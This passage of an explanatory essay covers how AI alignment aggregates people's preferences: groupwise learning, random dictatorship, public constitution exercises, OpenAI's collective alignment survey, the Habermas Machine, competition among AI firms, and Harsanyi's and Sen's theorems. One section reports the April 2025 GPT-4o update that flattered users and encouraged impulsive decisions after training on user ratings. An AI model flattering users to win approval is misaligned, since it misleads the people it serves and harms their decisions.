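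With enough comparisons, no single lottery can beat this policy by much in any group, even though each person answers only one question. Under the Bradley–Terry model, every group then gets the same worst-case limit on distortion that Nash learning gives the whole population, roughly *β*/2 for large *β*. If a group's members share a favourite answer and the training limits allow the model to give it, the group's distortion gets close to 1 or lower. The amount of data needed depends mainly on the size of the smallest group and grows slowly with the number of groups. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, the method can't improve on the *β*/2 limit.

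Brodkey and colleagues tested it with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and used other people's ratings to measure welfare. The six overlapping groups were all participants and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served group in this study and in a second one, in which a language model played people with different backgrounds and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue.

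| Method | Coffee | Why the sky is blue |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same method with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of every option, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

A distortion of 1.28 means that the worst-served group got about 78 per cent of the welfare its own best lottery would have provided, while 1.08 means about 93 per cent. The coffee result is less impressive when compared with choosing coffees evenly at random, which requires no training and scored 1.12. Random choice did better than both methods that learned one lottery for everybody, because those methods raised average welfare at the expense of several groups. It did much worse on the sky question, partly because two of the six explanations were wrong and few of the simulated raters liked them best.

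The researchers picked the coffee groups by judgment after looking at a separate part of the data, so a developer who chose less informative groups might gain less. All the policies had to stay fairly close to an even lottery, which limited how far any could favour one coffee.

### One model in place of a random ballot

Some choices can't differ from user to user, because one answer affects many people. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) consider using a random dictatorship for these cases, drawing a new person to decide each question. They prove that a single model can give everyone the same expected welfare as training a model for every person and picking one at random each time.

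Their proof assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, such as a patient's age or an answer's length. For every two-way choice the model will face, take the difference in features between the options and multiply it by the model's probability of choosing the first one, minus ½. The average over all the choices is the model's impact:

*impact = average of (feature difference × (probability of first option − ½))*

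Each person's welfare, compared with tossing a coin every time, is then the sum of the impact's components, weighted by that person's own weights. Two models with the same impact are therefore equally good for everyone, even if they answer individual questions differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that for any achievable impact, a single set of model parameters can produce it or get as close to it as developers like. The impact of a random dictatorship is always achievable because it is an average of the impacts each person would choose.

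They also find that standard RLHF can produce almost the same result if people choose consistently, everyone is equally likely to judge each question, and training and use involve the same mix of questions. In this case, the model chooses each option as often as the reward model predicts people would. The collapse towards one answer described earlier happens when strong optimisation instead pushes the model towards the option with the higher reward.

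As with a random ballot, nobody can gain by lying, but welfare can be much lower than the best achievable. Suppose 60 of a hundred people prefer brief answers and 40 prefer detailed ones, all equally strongly. A model that is always brief produces more welfare than one that chooses by coin toss, but a model that is brief 60 per cent of the time achieves only a fifth of that gain. If the split is 90 to 10, a model that is brief 90 per cent of the time achieves four-fifths of it. If a small group cares intensely and the majority hardly cares at all, almost all of the achievable welfare can be lost.

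Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the loss from four sets of real choices. The table also shows how often each person's estimated preferences predicted choices the researchers had held back.

| Choices about | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | Average majority margin | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Chatbot answers (data from Zhang and colleagues) | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
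| Which charity gets donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Whom a self-driving car should save | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The loss was smaller where majorities were larger. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features counted in an option's favour and differed over how much they counted. The self-driving car figure is rough because the estimated preferences predicted choices only slightly better than chance. The food data came from only 19 people.

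In the chatbot data, maximising average welfare, using standard RLHF and imitating a random dictatorship each left some people worse off than coin-tossing would have. A developer can instead maximise average welfare subject to a minimum for each person, which in effect gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. Average welfare fell as the minimum rose, mostly because of a small number of people with unusual preferences.

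### The price of personal answers

A system that gives each group its own answers needs data on who belongs to which group, both during training and whenever someone asks a question. In the coffee study, that data was people's age and gender and whether they had children. Chatbots with user accounts already store some personal details in settings and memory. Using those details to tailor answers gives companies a reason to collect more of them, or to guess what users haven't disclosed. The proportional and calibrated methods need no names or group labels during training, but without information about a user, they can't predict which answer that person would prefer.

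Group labels are also a crude guide, since Halpern and colleagues note that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. A model that gives religious users religious answers because of their religion will sometimes misjudge what they want, and they may reasonably resent the assumption. Letting people choose a viewpoint avoids the guess, though many may never change the default.

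Even an accurate guess can do harm, because a user whose chatbot always answers political questions from their existing point of view may never hear a good argument against it. Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small partly for this reason, so that people share a few broad viewpoints instead of each having a private one. Their experiments measured how well the ensembles matched people's preferences, but not whether using them changed anyone's opinions. An Overton answer exposes users to other views and requires no personal data, but it doesn't suit someone who just wants a speech in favour of more parks.

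Other people may also bear the consequences of an answer. Users can each choose their own coffee without affecting anyone else, but two patients can't both receive the same kidney. If a hospital's system followed the values of whichever doctor was using it, a patient's chances would depend on who was on duty. These cases need one policy for everybody, and a minimum level of welfare can protect the people who lose most from it. Somebody still has to set that minimum and decide whose preferences count, which Wojtowicz and colleagues describe as a governance question that their mathematics doesn't resolve.

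## What have public input and market demand done to AI behaviour?

In practice, the companies that train AI models decide whose preferences count. To learn what people want, they sometimes ask members of the public how a chatbot should behave, and they constantly watch what their customers use, rate and pay for.

### A thousand Americans choose rules for a chatbot

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked roughly 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly through Constitutional AI, in which a model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Anthropic's staff had put together the existing list of principles, called a constitution.

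Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the project in *Collective Constitutional AI*. The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but left out people who hadn't read about or discussed generative AI. In pilots without this filter, confused participants had submitted off-topic statements. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators kept 275 of the statements, removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that a list of principles couldn't satisfy, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

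Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. Huang and colleagues then gave each statement a score for "group-aware consensus":

*score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees*

They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. The table shows how three statements would score if group A had 80 per cent of the participants and group B 20 per cent.

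| Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Agreement overall | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Kept |
| 99% | 70% | 93% | 0.69 | Dropped |
| 95% | 10% | 78% | 0.10 | Dropped |

The statement with 93 per cent support loses to one with 86 per cent because it has weaker support in the smaller group, Group B. Group B can therefore block rules it dislikes, but it can't get its own rules adopted. Under the proportional rules used for committees, a united group of this size could have claimed 19 of the 95 places. The protection covers only the divisions that Polis detects. If 5 per cent of each group objected to a statement and everyone else agreed, the statement would score 0.90 and the objectors would have no effect.

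If Polis had sorted the hundred townspeople into three groups that wanted parks spending of 2, 5 and 9, any statement naming a level of spending would score zero. A statement that the town should publish its parks budget might score close to 1. The constitution would then leave out how much to spend on parks, which is the question that divides the town.

Similarly, *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's post about the American exercise, lists two statements that failed because the two groups disagreed about them: one that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences, and another that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. A model trained without either principle still has to answer questions that involve that conflict, and its answers will depend on the rest of its training. Other statements, including one that AI should have emotion, failed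 because few people in either group liked them.

Fairly few statements divided people, though. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. Many of the excluded statements were moderately popular, since the median score was 0.70.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, including age, disability and religion.

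On questions from American opinion surveys, however, the publicly trained model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, even though a representative sample of Americans had supplied its principles. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's principles on impartiality. Someone can hold strong views on immigration and still want a chatbot to keep out of the argument, so asking people for rules and copying their opinions are different ways to represent them and can change a model in opposite ways.

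The comparison may understate the effect of the new constitution, because Anthropic trained both models on the same prompts, some of which had nothing to do with the principles the public had added. Anthropic now thinks this was probably a mistake. The exercise had even less effect on Anthropic's products. According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic used one clause from the exercise to train a model that it released.

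### OpenAI's survey of its rules

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. They ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices, rather than proposing rules.

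OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. It agreed with the participants about 80 per cent of the time. That figure slightly overstates the Spec's agreement with participants, because the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it read the rules. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

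Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, focusing on preferences that participants shared. OpenAI's internal reviewers then chose among them. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified a rule to let models write political content on any topic for a broad audience. Participants also supported political content tailored to narrower audiences, but OpenAI rejected this because it could help campaigners target individuals on a large scale. Participants supported erotica for consenting adults as well, but OpenAI put off that decision.

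OpenAI had some reason to overrule the participants. They judged each answer by itself, so nobody asked them to weigh erotica against children's safety, or a persuasive message against the effect of sending millions like it. A process with time for discussion could have raised those trade-offs. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the amendments it drafted matched what they had meant.

The survey participants and many customers wanted ChatGPT to offer erotica, but advisers, engineers and investors had more influence over whether it did. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults, and Fortune (2025) described clear demand for such chatbots. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* relays reports that the company's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026,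 and that its age-detection system at times mistook about 12 per cent of minors for adults. OpenAI postponed the launch in March. Blaze Media's *Sexting with chatbots is too far, OpenAI decides* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company then shelved the feature indefinitely, after staff and investors raised concerns and the likely gains came to look small.

### Keeping the disagreements on record

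OpenAI's January 2026 follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), preserves more of the spread of preferences. It uses what the same participants had said a good answer to each prompt should do or avoid. Participants rated criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

It comes in two versions. The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context. The core version leaves out both requests. It keeps up to four criteria per prompt, chosen for high average ratings and compatibility with one another. Hitzig and colleagues say the core version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives"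 among participants.

They also tested how well each version predicted people's rankings of new answers. When they combined the rankings by averaging each answer's position, which is equivalent to the Borda count, the full version put 75 per cent of pairs in the right order and the core version 76 per cent. These scores can't show whether pruning removed minority views, because an average ranking already hides most of them. For individual people's choices, both versions were right only a little over 60 per cent of the time.

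### Drafting a statement a group can accept

These projects select from statements or criteria that people have already written, while Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes new statements. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, describes the system and reports experiments with 5,734 people in Britain.

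Small groups considered questions of public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age. The process went as follows:

1. Each member privately wrote an opinion.
2. A language model drafted several candidate statements for the whole group, using all the opinions.
3. A reward model predicted how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings and picked a winner.
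5. Members read the statement and wrote critiques of it.
6. The language model used the critiques to draft new versions, and the ranking began again.

The voting rule was the Schulze method, which always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. Given three drafts that backed spending levels of 2, 5 and 9, it would choose 5 for the townspeople. A conventional ballot is limited to options that someone has proposed, but the language model can write new ones. It might suggest moderate spending overall, with priority for the most neglected parks, and people who prefer 9 might like that more than a plain 5.

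The critiques gave minorities a second chance to affect the wording. Tessler and colleagues compared the texts mathematically and found that the revised statements included points from dissenting members while still respecting the majority's position. Participants preferred the machine's statements to ones written by human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and outside judges also rated them more highly. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points after the process. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public produced similar results.

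A preference of 56 to 44 is a modest win, but a machine can mediate for thousands of groups at once, which human mediators can't do. Each group ended up with a statement that most members could accept, which is useful for a joint letter or a compromise policy. However, readers couldn't tell from the statement how many members had initially held each view. The rise in agreement may mean that people had learned from one another, or that a well-written compromise had temporarily persuaded them.

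### Clicks and stated preferences

A public consultation might take place once a year, while data on what customers do arrives every second. Social media companies have used this kind of data for much longer than chatbot companies, and the best evidence on how well it reflects what people want comes from social media.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues studied about 800 Twitter users in February 2023. Twitter's algorithm chose tweets largely by predicting engagement, such as likes and replies. For each user, the researchers compared the algorithm's top choices with the tweets a newest-first feed would have shown, and asked the user about both.

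| Political tweets | Chosen by the algorithm | Newest first |
|---|---|---|
| Express anger | 62% | 52% |
| Express hostility to the other political side | 46% | 38% |

Users said the political tweets the algorithm picked made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer those tweets to the ones in the newest-first feed. Across all subjects, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so engagement was a partial guide to what they wanted. It was a poor guide mainly on politics, where people engage with tweets they would rather not see.

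Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets by whether each user said they wanted to see tweets like them, rather than by how the user behaved. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have strengthened echo chambers, because users were less keen on tweets from the other side.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that the problem is treating every choice as the same kind of evidence. A record of behaviour mixes a person's values with habit, impulse, social pressure and addiction. In their example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for the recommendation system, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for its investors. Each step discards some of what the user cared about. They want AI systems to represent the reasons behind people's choices, but concede that the approach is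 still mostly theoretical.

### When ratings produced flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI found that chatbot users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can mislead, as clicks can, even though a rating looks more like a considered judgment than a click does.

On 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. After widespread complaints, OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

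In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. It believed that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

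Before the release, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the version anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

A rating records how one person felt about one answer right after reading it. If a chatbot praises a bad business plan, the user may be pleased today and lose money next year, but the earlier rating will stay uncorrected. Ratings also come only from people who choose to give them. Training then combines them into a single reward for everybody, as RLHF does with comparisons, so even users who never asked for praise get more of it. However, the complaints that ended the episode also came from users. Public criticism convinced OpenAI there was a problem within days, when its ratings and trials had not.

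### Can rival companies keep one another honest?

If one company's chatbot flatters or misleads people, they can try another. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Aaron Roth and colleagues show that a user can do nearly as well with several misaligned advisers as with one perfectly aligned adviser, provided that the user's interests lie roughly within the range of the advisers' interests.

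Suppose someone wants help booking a hotel, and the benefit they get from a booking is *u*. Companies A and B both care about *u*, but A also has a deal with one hotel chain and B has a deal with its rival. Let *b* be 1 if the user books with A's partner and −1 if they book with B's. The companies' interests are then

*u_A = u + 3b*

*u_B = u − 3b*

The average of the two is exactly *u* because the biases cancel. In general, the condition requires some weighted average of the companies' interests, with no negative weights, to be close to the user's.

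To see why this helps, suppose that either company could tell the user everything relevant, but both hold something back and the user makes a poor booking. Full information would raise *u*, which is the average of *u_A* and *u_B*, so it would also raise at least one of them. That company would do better by telling the user everything, so the two can't both stay silent for long, even if neither is honest by nature.

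Collina and colleagues extend the argument to long conversations, to users who make mistakes, and to users who try out several systems and then stick with the best. But it fails if the companies share a bias. Suppose both also gain from every extra hour, *h*, that the user spends with a chatbot:

*u_A = u + 3b + 2h*

*u_B = u − 3b + 2h*

Every weighted average now includes 2*h*. The user gets nothing from the extra hours, so no mixture of the two companies matches the user's interests. Adding a third company with the same incentive wouldn't change this.

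The actual market doesn't fit the condition very well. The fixed costs of training a leading model are so high that only a handful of companies do it, which limits the range of interests they can span. With three companies, for example, the weighted averages of their interests form at most a flat triangle, while users differ in far more than two ways. The companies also share some incentives. One that sells advertising has more reason to prolong conversations than one that charges a flat monthly fee, since long conversations cost the second company money, but both want customers to come back.

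Zhang and colleagues found that models' answers leaned towards secular values and varied much less than people's, which gives a rough idea of the choice users have. A model's answers are not the same as its maker's interests, and the theorem allows for users slightly outside the range of companies' interests. But if those interests are as tightly clustered as the models' answers were, competition guarantees little to a user with traditional values.

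Competition also depends on users recognising which system serves them best. The people who tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before its release seemed to like it, so people trying out a system can prefer the fault that competition is supposed to remove. Competition is more reliable where users can check the result themselves, as they can with working software or a hotel room.

### Who writes the rules now?

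Companies still write the documents that govern their models. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully live up to them.

Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within whatever room is left. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that the Spec remains the only source of instructions at the highest level, which no user or developer can override. Users can explicitly override many of the lower-level principles.

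Within these limits, the new version leaves more to individual preference. OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that answers should suit each user's language, culture and tastes, and that a user's feedback and context are evidence of what they want. It kept a firmer rule about objectivity. Users may ask for an answer from a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one merely because it expects the user to enjoy hearing it. If models follow that rule, users will be able to steer them openly, and models won't flatter users by guessing what they want to hear.

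OpenAI invites public comments on the Spec and decides what to do with them. Ovadya and colleagues' scale for such arrangements runs from level 0, where a company decides alone, to level 5, where the public also controls when and how it gets to decide. At level 1, a public process produces advice that the company interprets as it likes. At level 2, the public's rules take effect unless the company vetoes or amends them through a procedure fixed in advance, and at level 3 the company can't veto them. Anthropic's constitution project and OpenAI's survey fit level 1.

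A higher level isn't always better, because Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding a company to the output of an unrepresentative or badly informed process could lock in poor decisions. A survey in which nobody has to weigh one goal against another is a weak basis for a binding rule. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) add in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that the public could have a say in more than rules of behaviour. A few people in each company usually also choose the training data, the model's design and what the training rewards, and decide whether to build a system for a given purpose.

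## Can an aggregate of preferences be an AI's objective?

Companies that consult the public still decide what to do with the answers. A more ambitious idea is to give the AI itself the objective of working out what people want as a group and acting on it. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this for extremely powerful systems, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

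### Three choices before any count

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers must still make ethical decisions under proposals like this, because a society has no single set of aggregate values to find. Designers first have to choose whose values to include (standing), how to measure them (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). Asking people to make these choices doesn't help, because someone must already have decided whom to ask and how to count the replies.

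Standing, meaning whose preferences count, can change a result even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose the town also counts eleven residents not yet born who will want to spend 9 on parks. Option 9 then beats option 5 by 56 to 55 and becomes the Condorcet winner.

Future people could vastly outnumber everyone alive today, and they can't vote. Parents look out for the interests of children, who also can't vote, but people generally care less about events the further off they are. Animals can't vote either. Baum imagines robots running a livestock farm. If they learn their values only from its managers, they may treat the animals more callously than human farmhands did. Animals can't answer a survey, so someone has to speak for them, and whoever speaks for a very large group of missing voters could decide the outcome.

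AI systems raise the opposite problem, because they may be too easy to add. If an AI deserved a vote and each copy got one, copying software would be enough to win any election. Baum sees no comfortable answer, since denying the vote to beings who deserve it, merely because they would win, resembles what South Africa's white minority did under apartheid. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) defend markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future, but they also warn that easily copied AI voters could break the system.

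The method of measuring preferences matters because what people say often differs from what they do. If an environmentalist drives fast, a self-driving car will learn to hurry by watching her drive, and to save energy by asking her how she should drive. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present, which found annual discount rates from −6 per cent to infinity. A harm of 100 in fifty years counts as about 2,200 today at −6 per cent, about 9 at 5 per cent, and nothing at an infinite rate.

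Designers would still have to make value judgments if an AI acted on what people would want after careful thought, as Yudkowsky proposed. Baum gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded through reasoning that having children is wrong and that humanity should die out. Designers would have to decide whether the AI should follow that conclusion or the view he probably started with.

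An aggregate of preferences depends heavily on the rule for combining them. Baum gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from whoever talked to it. People who talked to it more had more influence, so a persistent minority taught it to be obscene. Some values also can't be added up. If one person thinks nobody should ever be allowed to pollute heavily and another thinks nobody should ever restrict how people drive, an AI could find infinitely strong preferences on both sides.

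### Changing what there is to count

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about voters who misreport their preferences. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that people can also change who the voters are and what those voters want.

| Choice | Ways to bias the design | Ways to bias the population |
|---|---|---|
| Whose values count | Include only allies | Kill opponents, or stop them from taking part |
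| How to measure values | Ask loaded questions | Spread disinformation, or force people to assimilate |
| How to combine values | Group people to favour one side, as in gerrymandering | – |

An AI that follows the values of everyone alive would give people a reason to kill those who disagree with them. Baum imagines a country that falls behind in AI research and spends its money on weapons instead. If its rival builds a powerful AI that obeys all living humans, the first country could still get the AI it wants by killing the rival's population.

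Past killings have the same effect. Indigenous peoples would probably form a much larger share of the Americas' population without the genocides they suffered, and Baum says they tend to place more value on nature and future generations. An AI that simply counts today's population would give their values less weight than if the genocides had not happened.

Some influence of this kind is good. Teaching ethics changes what people value, and so does an honest political argument. Designers therefore need a standard for telling good influence from bad, and they can't get it from the aggregate, because influence determines what the aggregate is. Baum suggests, among other options, a hybrid in which an AI mainly promotes well-being and follows people's combined values where this does little harm to well-being.

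The danger depends on the stakes. Nobody would start a war to influence a chatbot's style, and laws against murder protect most people from the worst cases. Other objectives can be manipulated too. For example, someone could influence an AI that maximises happiness by changing how much happiness particular beings can feel. But an aggregate of values gives people a special reason to interfere with one another's beliefs.

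### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known formal argument for an aggregate is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It applies to people who follow expected utility theory, which means that they value a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an AI also follows this theory, and that whenever everyone prefers one option or gamble to another, so does the AI. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

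*U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)*

The weights are the same for every outcome *x*.

Other formulas fail because they can make an AI choose an option that everyone likes less. Suppose an AI values each outcome at the product of two people's utilities. It can give both people a utility of 4, for a product of 16, or toss a coin to decide which of them gets 9 and which gets 1, for a product of 9 either way. The AI prefers the certain outcome, but both people prefer the coin toss because it gives each of them an expected utility of 5. An AI that maximized the sum of their utilities would also choose the coin toss, which totals 10 rather than 8.

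The theorem does not determine the weights. An AI that gave one person a weight of 1 and everyone else 0 would still satisfy it, because it would never go against a unanimous preference. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that someone who had an equal chance of being any member of society, and didn't mind risk, would want to maximise average utility.

Equal weights, like Negishi's weights for markets, are meaningful only if everyone's utilities are on a common scale, and the theorem doesn't provide one. So we can't use it to tell whether each step matters more to the people at 9 than to their neighbours, and the choice between options 5 and 9 depends on that.

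The theorem also requires people to agree about probabilities, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes. Suppose Ana and Ben can either split a prize worth 10 equally or go to court, which costs them 3 each and gives the winner the whole prize. If both are 90 per cent sure of winning, each expects to gain 6 from going to court, so both prefer it to a share of 5. An AI that followed their unanimous preference would send them to court, even though at least one of them is wrong about the odds and they would end up with 4 between them instead of 10.

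People can also reject the theorem's premises. If two patients need one kidney equally badly, tossing a coin for it scores the same as giving it to either patient under an equally weighted sum of their utilities. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, and an AI that preferred it for that reason would violate expected utility theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rational agents needn't follow the theory. They also doubt that one person's preferences always fit a single scale, since someone choosing between two very different careers may find neither better without being indifferent.

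### Does everyone deserve a say?

Another argument for an aggregate is legitimacy. It is unfair for a few programmers to impose their values on everyone their systems affect, and Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. Ovadya and colleagues think democratic processes are particularly valuable for decisions that affect a whole society.

Baum finds the sentiment admirable but thinks it gives designers little guidance. Designers who use an aggregate impose their own views less, but they still impose them to some extent because they choose whose preferences count and how. He also examines the claim that large crowds make better ethical choices. That claim requires a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd, and anyone who has such a standard could give it to the AI directly.

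The argument from legitimacy also supports a weaker arrangement than giving an AI an aggregate objective. People can have an equal say by voting on fixed rules that the AI must follow, without the AI having to work out and maximise their preferences.

In 2025 the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argued that crowdsourced moral judgments, RLHF and constitutional AI don't achieve legitimacy either, because all three fail to accommodate reasonable moral disagreement. When a system gives a controversial answer, these methods don't give people who disagree a good reason to think it is correct, or a good political reason to accept it anyway.

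A comparison with elections supports the political half of their argument. Goldstein and Salib note that losers accept an election partly because they expect chances to win later. Someone who disagrees with a reward model usually had no vote on it and has no future vote scheduled. A company could partly fix this with regular, binding public votes, so the failure isn't inherent in the training methods. It is harder to see how a vote could convince anyone that a moral answer is *correct*.

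### Values and social roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to using preferences themselves as an AI's objective. They think people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence about those values but a poor replacement for them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that could generate copyrighted stories. Most might truthfully say yes, but the same people might say no if asked whether such a chatbot should exist. Adding up answers to the first question wouldn't reveal their answers to the second. Counting all raters equally can also do harm when most of them don't notice a particular form of discrimination, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people it affects.

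Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have AI systems follow norms suited to their social roles. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A good assistant should admit when it is unsure what someone wants, leave hard personal choices to that person and refuse to help them hurt others. They think RLHF already works partly this way, because companies often ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than whether they like it.

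The people concerned would negotiate these norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this more practical than building one system to maximise humanity's combined preferences. The calculation would be intractable, and no company or government able to build such a system would have an incentive to make it impartial. Agreeing on minimum standards is also easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome.

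Role norms explain much of what people expect from an assistant, but they bring back the problem of aggregation. People disagree about what a good assistant should say about abortion or immigration, and someone has to choose between their versions of the role. The public constitution that Anthropic tested mostly left out such disagreements. Where people don't actually agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let designers use norms that people *would* agree to, which gives considerable power to whoever predicts that agreement.

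### When rights conflict with unanimity

Under both Harsanyi's theorem and the Pareto principle, a unanimous preference is decisive. In 1970 Amartya Sen showed that following unanimous preferences can conflict with individual rights. In his example, a prude, a libertine or nobody will read the only copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

- The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine enjoy it.
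- The libertine would most like the prude to have to read it, then to read it himself, and least of all for nobody to read it.

Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book when the alternative is that nobody does. The prude's right makes "nobody" better than "the prude", and the libertine's right makes "the libertine" better than "nobody". But both men prefer "the prude" to "the libertine", so every outcome is worse than one of the others. Whichever outcome an AI chose, it would override either someone's right or a preference both men share. Sen proved that if people may have any preferences, no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also give at least two people a protected choice of this kind.

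The men could agree that the prude will read the book and the libertine won't. Both would prefer this to exercising their rights, but enforcing the agreement would mean checking what each reads in private.

Another reply is to ignore preferences about other people's reading. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly separate preferences about one's own welfare from views about what is best overall. If an AI counted only the first kind, the libertine would read the book, the prude wouldn't, and the conflict would disappear. However, the same filter would remove people's concern for animals and future generations, which may be the only influence those groups have. A designer who wants to keep compassion and discard meddling has to judge which preferences belong to each category.

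### The operator and everyone else

Many AI systems aren't designed to serve everybody. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) calls a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues the goals of society, including everyone the system affects.

They illustrate the difference with two developers. Ted builds a program to screen job applications and removes any mention of race to avoid bias. The program infers race from names and addresses and still produces biased decisions, so it fails at direct alignment. Mark builds a recommendation system that keeps people on a social network. He learns that it is increasing political polarisation but leaves it running. His system does what he wants but fails at social alignment.

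Direct and social alignment differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor were compensated. Operators have reason to fix a system that disobeys them, but they may have none to fix one that obeys them and harms strangers. Customers' demand for useful AI can therefore improve direct alignment while doing little for social alignment. Korinek and Balwit would accept some harmful effects. A system that creates a lot of value but displaces some jobs may be worth having, provided that someone has weighed the losses.

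In principle, society could do this weighing with a complete ranking of outcomes, but Arrow's theorem makes one hard to construct. Korinek and Balwit therefore propose that AI systems follow only the rankings that nearly everyone agrees on. In the town, everybody prefers spending 9 on parks to spending 10, and everybody prefers 2 to 0. They don't all agree on how to rank amounts between 2 and 9, because the people who want 2 always prefer the lower of two such amounts and the people who want 9 prefer the higher. Requiring only 80 per cent agreement still wouldn't produce a ranking of 2, 5 and 9.

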